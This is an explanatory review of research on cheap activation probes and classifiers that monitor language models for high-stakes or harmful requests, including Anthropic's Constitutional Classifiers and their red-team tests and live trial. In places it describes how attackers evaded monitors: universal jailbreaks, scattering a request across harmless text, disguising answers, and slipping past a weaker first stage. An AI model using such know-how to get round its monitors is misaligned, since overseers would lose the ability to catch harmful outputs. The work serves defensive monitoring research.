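The attention probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six external sets. This means it ranked the low-stakes example above the high-stakes one in under 1% of synthetic pairs, but in an average of about 8% of pairs on the external sets. It scored 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, which implies an average of about 0.91 on the other four. The six-set average gives every dataset equal weight, although MTS Dialog has only 86 examples, so few that an AUROC near 0.9 is uncertain by about ±0.06.

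Some of the errors have obvious causes. On Mental Health, the probes often flagged very short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, they missed cases where the stakes depended on who was using the model. A stock price, for example, is routine information unless a company is trading on it. McKenzie and colleagues also wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. Serious requests scored lower when they contained jokes or ethical language (one prompt advocated "responsible money laundering"). A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

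None of the six datasets is a sample of traffic to a deployed service. HH-RLHF comes closest, since it consists of people's conversations with a chatbot, but it includes prompts meant to test the model's behaviour. Half of each set is high-stakes, so the tests don't measure what share of flags would be correct at a realistic base rate. No test input was longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the results don't cover very long conversations.

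### Comparison with language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned monitors, which were Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters that read the text directly. They scored messages with the prompted monitors by comparing how likely the model was to continue with "high-stakes" or with "low-stakes", which avoided refusals. They tried four prompts and kept the best one for each model. For the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced the model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic messages as the probes.

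By average AUROC, the probes beat every 1-billion-parameter monitor, both versions of Gemma-12B and the prompted Llama-8B. The fine-tuned Llama-8B and the largest prompted models did better than the probes. Probes also performed well on models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. An attention probe on Gemma-27B averaged 0.913, and one on Llama-8B averaged 0.887, slightly above the 0.877 for the prompted Llama-8B.

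The probes look weaker at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best one caught about 43% of high-stakes cases and the prompted Llama-70B caught about 55%. Even the prompted Llama-8B caught more than the probes, despite its lower AUROC. On HH-RLHF, the fine-tuned monitors did about as poorly as the probes at low false-positive rates, and the prompted monitor did better. The probes and the fine-tuned monitors were trained on the same generated messages, which may partly explain their poor results, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

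McKenzie and colleagues combined the two kinds of monitor by sending the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and averaging the two scores. When they used the fine-tuned Llama-8B on only 40% of the cases, the combination performed as well as Llama-8B did on all of them. They don't recommend this selection rule for a real service. It would work badly where harm is rare, because if one conversation in a thousand is harmful, those around the median are almost all harmless.

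### Adding examples from the target dataset

Four of the test sets (HH-RLHF, ToolACE, MT Samples and MTS Dialog) had separate development data that McKenzie and colleagues could use for training. They took a probe already trained on the synthetic messages and trained it for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) on a small development sample with equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples. For comparison, they trained other probes on the development sample alone. They repeated each run five times.

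In their summary post, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it to above 0.97. With 256 examples, about 3% of the size of the synthetic set, the probes beat every language-model monitor, including the prompted Llama-70B. The comparison is uneven, however, because McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the monitors on development data.

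The synthetic messages remained useful, since probes trained on both sources did better than probes trained only on development data. The advantage was very large with few development examples and shrank as their number grew, but it was still present at 256. Checkervarty later used learning curves on four of the six test sets to examine more closely how much generated data a probe needs.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried merging the two sources into one training set, with five copies of each development example, and got slightly worse results than with the two-stage method. Even with the copies, the 32 development examples make up only 2% of the merged set, whereas the two-stage method trains on them alone for its last 20 epochs.

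This doesn't prove that 32 real conversations can fix a synthetic harm probe. ToolACE is synthetic, and two of the other three datasets are medical. The added examples also came from the same dataset as the test examples, and GPT-4o labelled both. The probe could have improved by adapting to the text's style, its usual subjects or the way GPT-4o rates it, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Balanced samples are also much harder to find in traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding the 16 harmful conversations for a balanced sample of 32 would mean labelling about 16,000 random conversations.

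McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing, who trained probes for GPT-4o on real data and found that some beat prompting. The synthetic probes for Llama-3.3-70B needed examples from the target data to beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the smaller gap between training and test data in Tillman and Mossing's study, and partly to their own stronger prompted monitors.

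### GPT-4o as author and judge

GPT-4o wrote the training messages, then used the same labelling prompt to filter them and to label the test data. The tests therefore can't reveal kinds of high-stakes situations that both GPT-4o and the probe miss.

The study's main contributors, who checked a sample of the labels by hand, agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of examples and with each other on 77.6%. It seems odd that people should agree more with a model than with each other, but simple arithmetic can explain it. Suppose that each person departs from GPT-4o's label 13.3% of the time, independently of the other. Two people then agree if both accept the label or both reject it, which happens in

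0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 76.9%

of cases, very close to the actual figure. The same calculation works fairly well for each dataset:

| Test set | Person and GPT-4o agree | Two people agree | Expected if departures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| MT Samples | 93.2% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| MTS Dialog | 83.8% | 78.4% | 72.8% |
| ToolACE | 87.2% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
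| Aya Redteaming | 75.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Mental Health | 92.3% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

If the raters had shared an understanding of "high-stakes" that GPT-4o lacked, they would have rejected its label on the same examples and agreed with each other more often than predicted in the last column. There is little sign of this, which is some evidence for GPT-4o's labels. But the margins of error for agreement between two people are 12 to 21 percentage points per dataset, which could easily hide a shared objection. The raters also designed the study, and outside experts might have understood the term differently.

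On Aya Redteaming, two people agreed on the stakes only slightly more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance. The probes still beat every monitor on this set except the prompted Llama-70B, which uses the same underlying model as the probes. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that judgements of stakes are particularly fuzzy here and may vary between language models. The AUROC of 0.90 therefore shows that the probe can reproduce GPT-4o's ratings of these prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the probe recognises danger in several languages.

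A probe can match GPT-4o's labels better than people do. A typical rater's yes-or-no answers would give an AUROC of about 0.87 on a balanced test set, while the probes reached 0.97 with 256 target examples. This comparison slightly favours the probes, because they give graded scores, which usually produce a higher AUROC than yes-or-no answers. Even so, a further gain at this level could simply mean that the probe has become better at imitating GPT-4o. The test also gives the probes some advantage over the prompted monitors, which were never trained on GPT-4o's examples or labels.

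McKenzie and colleagues sought outside support for their labels by comparing GPT-4o's stakes ratings with scores for deceptive behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B. The two rose together in some datasets, were unrelated in others and moved in opposite directions in one. This is weak support for the labels, although deception and stakes are different enough that a close match was unlikely.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* later used the same six datasets to test a method that trains a probe to base its score on several passages instead of a few alarming words. Compared with an earlier probe that also scores text as the model produces it, the method raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on chemical-weapons data, but by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on the high-stakes datasets. The paper attributes the probes' weaker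 results on the high-stakes datasets partly to shorter texts and partly to a broad, loosely specified definition of high stakes that no experts had validated.

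## How much generated data a probe needs, and how real data compares

McKenzie and colleagues generated about 8,000 messages to train probes for one concept. In a preprint from October 2026, Checkervarty, an independent researcher, asked how few would be enough and whether the number depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Checkervarty also trained probes on examples from the same sources as the test data, so generated and real examples can be compared directly for a harm probe.

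### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts. "High-stakes" has the same meaning as in McKenzie and colleagues' study and is tested on four of their test sets. "Harmful" means that someone could come to harm by following the assistant's reply. "Instruction" means that the reply does what the user asked. Harmful has four test sets and instruction has six. The fourteen sets contain 6,462 conversations, and each set is half positive and half negative examples.

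| Harmful test set | Harmful reply | Harmless reply | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Dilemmas | An AI in an institutional role puts efficiency or revenue before people | The same AI protects them | 136 |
| Daily-Dilemmas | Advice on a personal dilemma that damages someone | Advice that spares them | 196 |
| Refusal | Carries out a dangerous request | A templated refusal | 400 |
| Ant-HH | Helps with a damaging request | Helps with a different, harmless request | 134 |

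This concept of harm is broader than physical injury and differs from misuse. Advice that leads someone to lose a relationship or a job counts as harmful, even if the person asking meant well. Of the four sets, refusal is closest to what an operator usually wants to catch.

Four language models wrote the training data: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. For each concept, each model wrote 600 conversations from a general prompt and 600 from a detailed prompt. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example. The detailed prompt also described the kind of conversation in each test set, as a developer might after learning what the service's traffic looks like.

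Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight random draws at each size. The main results are for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Three smaller models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, serve as a check. To decide when to stop training, Checkervarty used labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets (290 for harmful). So even the probes trained on generated text relied on some real labels, and a developer without any might get worse results.

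### The half-gain size

A learning curve shows how a probe's AUROC rises as the training set grows. Checkervarty fitted each curve with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples. L is the starting value, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. The remaining constant, m, is the half-gain size. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the probe has made half of its total gain.

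Take two invented curves with L = 0.5, U = 0.9 and k = 1. With 80 examples, a probe with m = 22 reaches

0.5 + 0.4 / (1 + 22/80) ≈ 0.81

and one with m = 164 reaches

0.5 + 0.4 / (1 + 164/80) ≈ 0.63

These two values of m are the medians in the study, 22 for both high-stakes and harmful and 164 for instruction. A working monitor usually needs more than half of the gain. When k = 1, a probe needs nine times as many examples to reach 90% of its gain as to reach half of it, or about 200 examples when m = 22.

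When Checkervarty cut the training set from 590 to 80 examples written from detailed prompts, harm probes on Gemma lost between 0.01 and 0.06 of AUROC, depending on which model generated the examples, while instruction probes lost between 0.08 and 0.21. But 80 examples won't be enough for every model, because harm probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B were still improving at 590.

Across 383 curves, the choice of test set explains 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), mostly through differences between concepts. The generating model, the probed model and the level of prompt detail together explain less than 10%. About half of the variation is unexplained, partly because individual fits are imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are much more reliable than any single value.

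Checkervarty used one probe design throughout, but reading activations differently can reduce the amount of data needed. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trained the probe on the resulting activations. They recommend this method because it needs less training data, but the model has to process the text again, which uses up much of the compute a probe would save.

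### When one kind of conversation covers another

Instruction probes need much more data than probes for the other concepts. Checkervarty attributes most of the difference to coverage, meaning how well examples of one kind of conversation prepare a probe for the other kinds. Instruction also has six test sets while the other concepts have four, but this alone doesn't explain the difference. To measure coverage, Checkervarty trained probes for each test set on examples of its own kind, on the whole training set, and on the whole set minus that kind. It also trained a probe on one kind and scored it on the others. The table gives medians, with results for generated examples first and real ones second.

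| Generated / real | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, whole set | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain without own kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUROC on the other kinds | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

A probe needs roughly the same number of examples to learn a single kind of conversation, whatever the concept. For high-stakes, almost any kind will do, because a probe trained on doctors' reports also works on chatbot conversations. For instruction, a probe trained to recognise unjustified refusals learns little about replies that contradict a source document, so the training data has to cover more kinds. This need for wider coverage explains 79% of the difference in half-gain size between instruction and the other concepts with generated data, and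 66% with real data.

The median for Harmful falls in between, but Refusal is an important exception. A generated training set with no examples of Refusal's kind delivered only 35% of the possible gain on it. A developer therefore can't rely on examples of bad personal advice to train a probe to detect dangerous compliance.

The transfer scores for generated data are also too high. When Checkervarty scored the same probes on the actual test sets, the score for "harmful" fell from 0.86 to 0.73, and the score for "high-stakes" fell from 0.98 to 0.80. The kinds in a generated set are probably more alike than their real counterparts, because one model wrote them all.

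Checkervarty nevertheless suggests that developers who haven't seen any traffic use the generated transfer score, T, to plan their budget. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation, the half-gain size for the whole set is roughly the half-gain size for one kind multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier is 1 when T = 1, because every kind substitutes for the others, and K when T = 0.5 (chance), because nothing transfers. For harmful, with K = 4 and T = 0.86, the rule gives about 1.8, close to the measured median of 2.1. On individual test sets, it was within a factor of two of the measured value in 8 of 13 cases with generated data and 12 of 14 with real data. Its largest error among the harmful sets was on Ant-HH, where it predicted 1.9 and the measured value was 16.

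### Real examples reach a higher level

The half-gain size describes how quickly a probe approaches its best score, but not how good that score is. The next table compares the average AUROC of probes trained on real and generated examples. The figures for generated examples are calculated from Checkervarty's results and averaged over the four generating models with detailed prompts.

| Training examples | Harmful, real | Harmful, generated | High-stakes, real | High-stakes, generated | Instruction, real | Instruction, generated |
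|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.804 | 0.582 | 0.587 |
| 30 | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.884 | 0.647 | 0.636 |
| 80 | 0.928 | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| 170 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.749 |
| 590 | – | 0.891 | 0.961 | 0.933 | – | 0.841 |

With 30 examples or fewer, real data has no clear advantage over generated data, and it does worse for high-stakes probes. With 80 or more, real data is clearly better for harmful and instruction probes. A probe for harmful content trained on 170 real examples misorders about 5% of harmful–harmless pairs, compared with about 9% for the best generated set of any size.

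The fitted levels show a similar gap when a probe trains only on the kind of conversation it will be tested on. Every curve approaches an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 with real examples, while the median level with generated examples is 0.96 for harmful, 0.95 for high-stakes and 0.84 for instruction. Adding more generated examples of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because generated conversations differ from real ones in some way that affects the probe.

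Still, this comparison favours real data, because the "real" training examples come from the same sources as the test set. They are not a sample of user traffic. A probe can also pick up shortcuts that the training and test sets share. In Refusal, every harmless reply is a templated refusal, so a probe that detects the template would do very well. In Ant-HH, the harmless conversations come from one collection and most of the damaging ones from another, where people were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so a probe could learn to tell the collections apart. Some of the training sets are also tiny. Ant-HH has only 44 real training examples, and its near-perfect level is partly an extrapolation.

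Ant-HH matters most for the comparison with user traffic, because it consists of people's own messages to a chatbot. Generated data also did worst on it. Going from 80 to 590 generated examples raised AUROC only from 0.717 to 0.736, and for every generating model, examples written for a different test set worked better than those written for Ant-HH. Checkervarty then had Claude Opus 5 read the Ant-HH files and write five new prompts for the generator, which raised the fitted level to between 0.87 and 0.92. This suggests that the original prompt left out something important, but it isn't a fair test of what a developer could achieve, because Claude had also seen the test examples.

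The labels may also lower the score. When Claude audited contested Ant-HH examples, it rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they reflected the user's request rather than the assistant's reply. Generating more data about harmful replies would not teach a probe to match those labels.

### Better prompts and automated attacks

Telling the generating model more about the test sets hardly helped probes for the harmful concept. Probes trained on 590 examples from general prompts scored between 0.87 and 0.89. Detailed prompts added at most 0.03, and with Llama as the generator they lowered the score by 0.03. With three of the four generators, probes trained on only 30 examples from general prompts came within 0.03 of their final score. Instruction probes benefited much more from detailed prompts, gaining 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators.

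Llama's results also show that no single generator suits every purpose. Its detailed examples held up best of the four in small training sets for instruction and high-stakes probes, but were the worst for harmful probes at every size from 30 upwards. Mixing examples from several generators steadily improved the high-stakes probes but made little difference to the harmful probes.

Automated red-teaming looks for examples that the current probe gets wrong. Checkervarty started with a probe trained on 50 generated conversations and asked a language model to write more that the probe would misclassify. GPT-5.1 judged the true label of each attempt. When GPT-5.1 was confident and the probe was wrong, Checkervarty added the conversation to the training set, along with a minimally edited version from the opposite class. It then trained a new probe. Checkervarty ran this process ten times, with about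 150 attempts per type of error each time.

The first round lowered the average AUROC of the harmful probes from 0.876 to about 0.84. After ten rounds it was 0.888 when the attacker was given only the concept and 0.878 when it was also given the detailed description. With the detailed description, instruction probes gained 0.12 and high-stakes probes 0.05. The harmful probes' remaining errors were concentrated on Ant-HH. An attacker can find mistakes only in the kinds of conversation it generates, and the judge can correct them only by its own standard of harm, so the method may never cover the text that real users write.

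These scores are all AUROCs on balanced test sets. The study covers only three concepts and doesn't report catch rates at low false-positive rates. A probe for cyberattacks or chemical weapons could resemble either the harmful probe or the instruction probe in how well training on one kind of example carries over to another.

### Many kinds of data, or more of each

Earlier research usually recommended adding more kinds of data rather than more examples of each kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained on a single dataset was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged only 54% on eight others, where guessing would get 50%. When they trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rose to about 70%. Ten examples per dataset worked roughly as well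 as 800, so about 400 varied examples could replace more than 30,000.

That fits with Checkervarty's half-gain sizes of 7 to 17 examples per kind, but the coverage results show that extra kinds help most when the existing ones don't cover them. In the high-stakes study, one kind could have replaced most of the others, whereas a set of instruction examples needs every kind that the probe will encounter.

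Probes may also transfer better from long text to short than from short to long. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that detect made-up names, dates and citations. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, but those trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many short examples they had. Short examples may therefore be poor training data for a probe used on long conversations.

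A developer may also have a handful of confirmed attacks and want to generate more like them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with spam, which is much easier to recognise than most harm. They gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones. For the best probes, adding one generated email per real email helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. When generated emails brought the total to ten or twenty times the number of real ones, performance got worse, particularly when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

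Harmless examples are usually easy to get, and they can partly make up for a shortage of harmful ones. With one to ten spam emails, training on 1,750 legitimate emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised AUROC by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, it made no difference to AUROC. The benefit didn't carry over reliably to text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 but the catch rate at 1% false positives fell by three percentage points. Extra harmless traffic may therefore help most on the service it comes from.

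### Replies written by another model

A probe that reads the assistant's replies has another possible mismatch between training and use. On a live service, the monitored model writes the replies. In a generated training set, a different model usually writes them, and the monitored model only processes the finished text. Researchers call such replies "off-policy", and the monitored model's activations may differ on text it would not have written. The problem matters less for probes that read only the user's prompt, because the monitored model doesn't write the prompt in either case.

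In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of how the replies were produced varies greatly between behaviours, according to Checkervarty's summary. It is largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply and smaller for those visible in its wording. A reply with instructions for making a weapon is harmful whoever wrote it, so a probe for such replies might be affected less than one for deception. The researchers also concluded that moving to a new subject area may require much more diverse training data.

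Research on hallucinations suggests that it may not matter much which model wrote the training text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did almost as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUROC within 0.02. Both sets contained errors that a model had made without being asked to. The probes were also stronger than linear probes, because training adjusted the monitored model as well.

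Deliberately edited examples seem to be a bigger problem. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used two sets of hallucinations. One contained mistakes that Llama-2-13B made itself. For the other, editors changed a correct summary, or changed the source text so that a correct reply no longer matched it. Probes trained on the edited examples did poorly at detecting the model's own mistakes, even though the editors had aimed for realistic errors.

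Developers of harm probes often can't avoid off-policy replies, because a model trained to refuse rarely writes harmful ones unless someone jailbreaks it. Checkervarty's test sets don't show how much using such replies hurts a probe's performance, since the replies in those sets come mainly from existing datasets and templates. To find out, a developer would need to jailbreak the monitored model, label the replies it writes, and test the probe on them.

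## Training data generated from a written policy: Anthropic's classifiers and probes

Checkervarty gave the generating models a definition of harm and, at most, a description of each test set. Anthropic gives its models a much longer written policy that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. It first trained text classifiers on the resulting data, and later probes. Those probes have since been tested against paid attackers and on a month of live traffic, a harder test than most probes trained on generated text have had.

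### From policy to training set

Anthropic calls the policy a constitution. The one published in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with chemical weapons. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the rules on buying them. The harmless part is much longer and lists ordinary chemistry (such as the chemistry of cooking) as well as subjects outside chemistry, both harmless (such as gardening) and harmful (such as phishing). A request for help with phishing counts as harmless in this dataset because the classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons.

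Some of the harmless entries reuse words from the harmful list, such as "Purification of natural gas" and "Increasing concentration when working". Sharma and colleagues don't explain why, but these entries look like hard negatives that stop a classifier from relying on words like "purification".

The constitution becomes a training set in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to answer without refusing, writes queries for every category.
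2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Automated transformations translate or paraphrase the text, change the instructions that precede the conversation, or put the request into a known style of jailbreak. They can also be combined. The meaning stays the same, so the label carries over.
5. Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless queries and replies to hold down refusals. It collected this pool from contractors, not from its users.

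The replies are a contrast set in the strict sense because a harmful and a harmless reply can share the same query. Harmful and harmless queries come from different categories, so they are only loosely matched.

Sharma and colleagues also tried automated red-teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes long attack conversations. Many of these attacks never got an answer to the forbidden question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. After filtering, the attacks improved the classifiers. To balance them, Anthropic added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons. But it left all of this data out of its later chemical-weapons classifiers because the "harmless" examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

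### Quantity, variety and harmless examples

The first version of the classifiers resisted attackers well but was far too strict for ordinary users. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject area. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody found one, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentions one from a bug-bounty programme. The same system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

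For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of harmless subjects, added training data and transformations, and reset the thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The model with classifiers blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without them. All the attempts disguised the same ten questions, so the test is a better measure of how the classifiers handle new disguises than of how they handle new requests.

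Several experiments varied the training data:

- **Quantity.** Classifiers trained on more of the generated data caught substantially more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate.
- **Variety.** Adding more kinds of transformation generally helped as well. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a quarter of the training data and varied only the number of transformations, so we can't tell whether translations or jailbreak styles helped more.
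- **Harmless examples.** When they removed all the generated harmless data and kept the contractors' pool, the classifiers did much worse. Including the generated data improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because without them it may give harmless text high scores. It then needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through. Removing any one of the three harmless groups also hurt performance, particularly for the classifier that reads replies. These experiments removed data without replacing it, so part of the loss could come from the smaller training set.

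The average refusal rate is low, but the rate for chemistry is much higher. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat conversations, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much more advanced test. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness.

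### Cheap monitors trained on the same kind of data

Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate classifier to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of each conversation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore tested whether probes could learn from the same kind of data. They used an early version of the dataset, with about 70,000 prompts, all written by Claude 3.5 models. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about biological weapons.

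The monitors read only the prompt, which makes up most of the text. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. A dangerous passage can easily get lost in an input of that length. Cunningham and colleagues compared three kinds of probe:

- A mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt.
- An EMA probe, named after the exponential moving average, is trained in the same way but scores each token separately when in use. It keeps a running average and takes the highest value that this average reaches.
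- A suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activation at its last token.

The running average in the EMA probe is

EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t and the average starts at 0. Suppose that four consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 1 and all the others score 0. The mean score is only 0.004, but the running average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, so the EMA score is 0.94.

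Cunningham and colleagues also retrained the last layer or layers of the monitored model as a classifier, and trained four smaller models for comparison. The compute figures below are percentages of what the monitored model uses. The figures for the mean probe, EMA probe and retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

| Monitor | Extra compute | Performance |
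|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate model (0.6%) |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate model costing 25% |

About 4,000 of the harmful test examples were dangerous biology questions altered by transformations, including some absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from the outside red-teamers who had attacked the earlier classifiers. The harmless examples included prompts from OR-Bench, so false-positive rates should be higher here than in ordinary use.

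Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under the curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, because they considered catch rates at a single false-positive rate too noisy. The logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. This measure suits rare harms better than ordinary AUROC, but an operator can't use it to determine how many attacks a particular probe would miss.

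Performance on generated data predicted performance on the test sets poorly. The classifiers with only a few retrained layers had much higher loss on examples like their training data than fully trained models with similar test results. A developer who compared monitors only on held-out synthetic prompts could therefore have rejected some of the best ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also used the monitors as a first stage, sending suspicious prompts to a classifier as large as the monitored model. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, then

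total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

If an EMA probe costs 0.1% as much as running the monitored model and sends 5% of traffic to the large classifier (f = 5%), monitoring costs 5.1% as much as running the model, compared with 100% when all traffic goes to the large classifier. The best combinations cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance on the test sets.

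Cunningham and colleagues caution that the red-teamers attacked different classifiers on different models and knew nothing about the probes. Someone attacking a probe directly might do better, especially because the probe is part of the model under attack. A two-stage system could also be vulnerable if attackers learn to get past the weaker first stage. The researchers therefore call for adaptive red-teaming, in which people attack the actual system and adjust to its defences, before anyone relies on the results.

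The choice of red-team prompts may also make the test easier. Cunningham and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced a harmful reply according to an output classifier. The test therefore leaves out attacks whose harmful replies the classifier failed to flag. If the classifier was trained on generated data similar to the probes' training data, the probes might have missed the same attacks.

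### The probes in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's next system faced direct attacks. Red-teamers had beaten the earlier classifiers by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, describes monitors that counter these attacks by reading the prompt and reply together and updating their score as the reply appears.

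For the main probe experiments, the researchers used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The training data again came from a constitution, this time for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the generated yes-or-no labels with scores from a classifier they had fine-tuned on the same kind of data, but the original labels worked about equally well. Both kinds of label derive from the constitution, so comparing them can't reveal mistakes in it.

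Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the dataset didn't improve it, whereas the text classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' study kept improving with more data. Checkervarty's harm probes also levelled off early, which suggests that a linear probe soon learns what it can from a given source. But Anthropic doesn't say how large the full dataset was, so a quarter of it could still be many conversations.

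Each conversation has only one label, although much of a harmful conversation may be harmless. Suppose two conversations begin with the same innocent question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening, because one of its two labels is "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers average the log-odds over 16 tokens at a time and give passages with higher averages more weight in the loss. The weights follow the softmax formula that McKenzie and colleagues used to pool token scores, with the constant set to 1 instead of 5. If one passage averages −3 and another averages 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score an innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. In a harmless conversation, any passage with a high score dominates the loss, so training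 strongly discourages false alarms. The averaging and the weighting each improved performance, and combining them worked best.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests its monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with each monitor set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The attack success rate with the probe was about 1.4%, lower than with a small separate classifier and slightly higher than with one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack success rate isn't quite the probe's false-negative rate, because an attack also fails if the model doesn't give a harmful answer. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, despite having the same refusal rate on WildChat.

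Averaging the log-odds from the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two separate text classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Anthropic's evidence suggests that a probe can add information without new training examples.

### A month of live traffic

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a Haiku classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. A probe working alone at the same threshold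 would have refused the full 5.5%.

Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, so the figure is still useful as an upper limit. Without labels for the traffic, nobody can tell what share of the refusals was correct or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

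The company also claims an 87% drop from the earlier refusal rate of 0.38%. That figure came from different classifiers with a different constitution, and it measured the increase in refusals on a much smaller sample. *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides a better comparison:

| System | Refusals on live traffic | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
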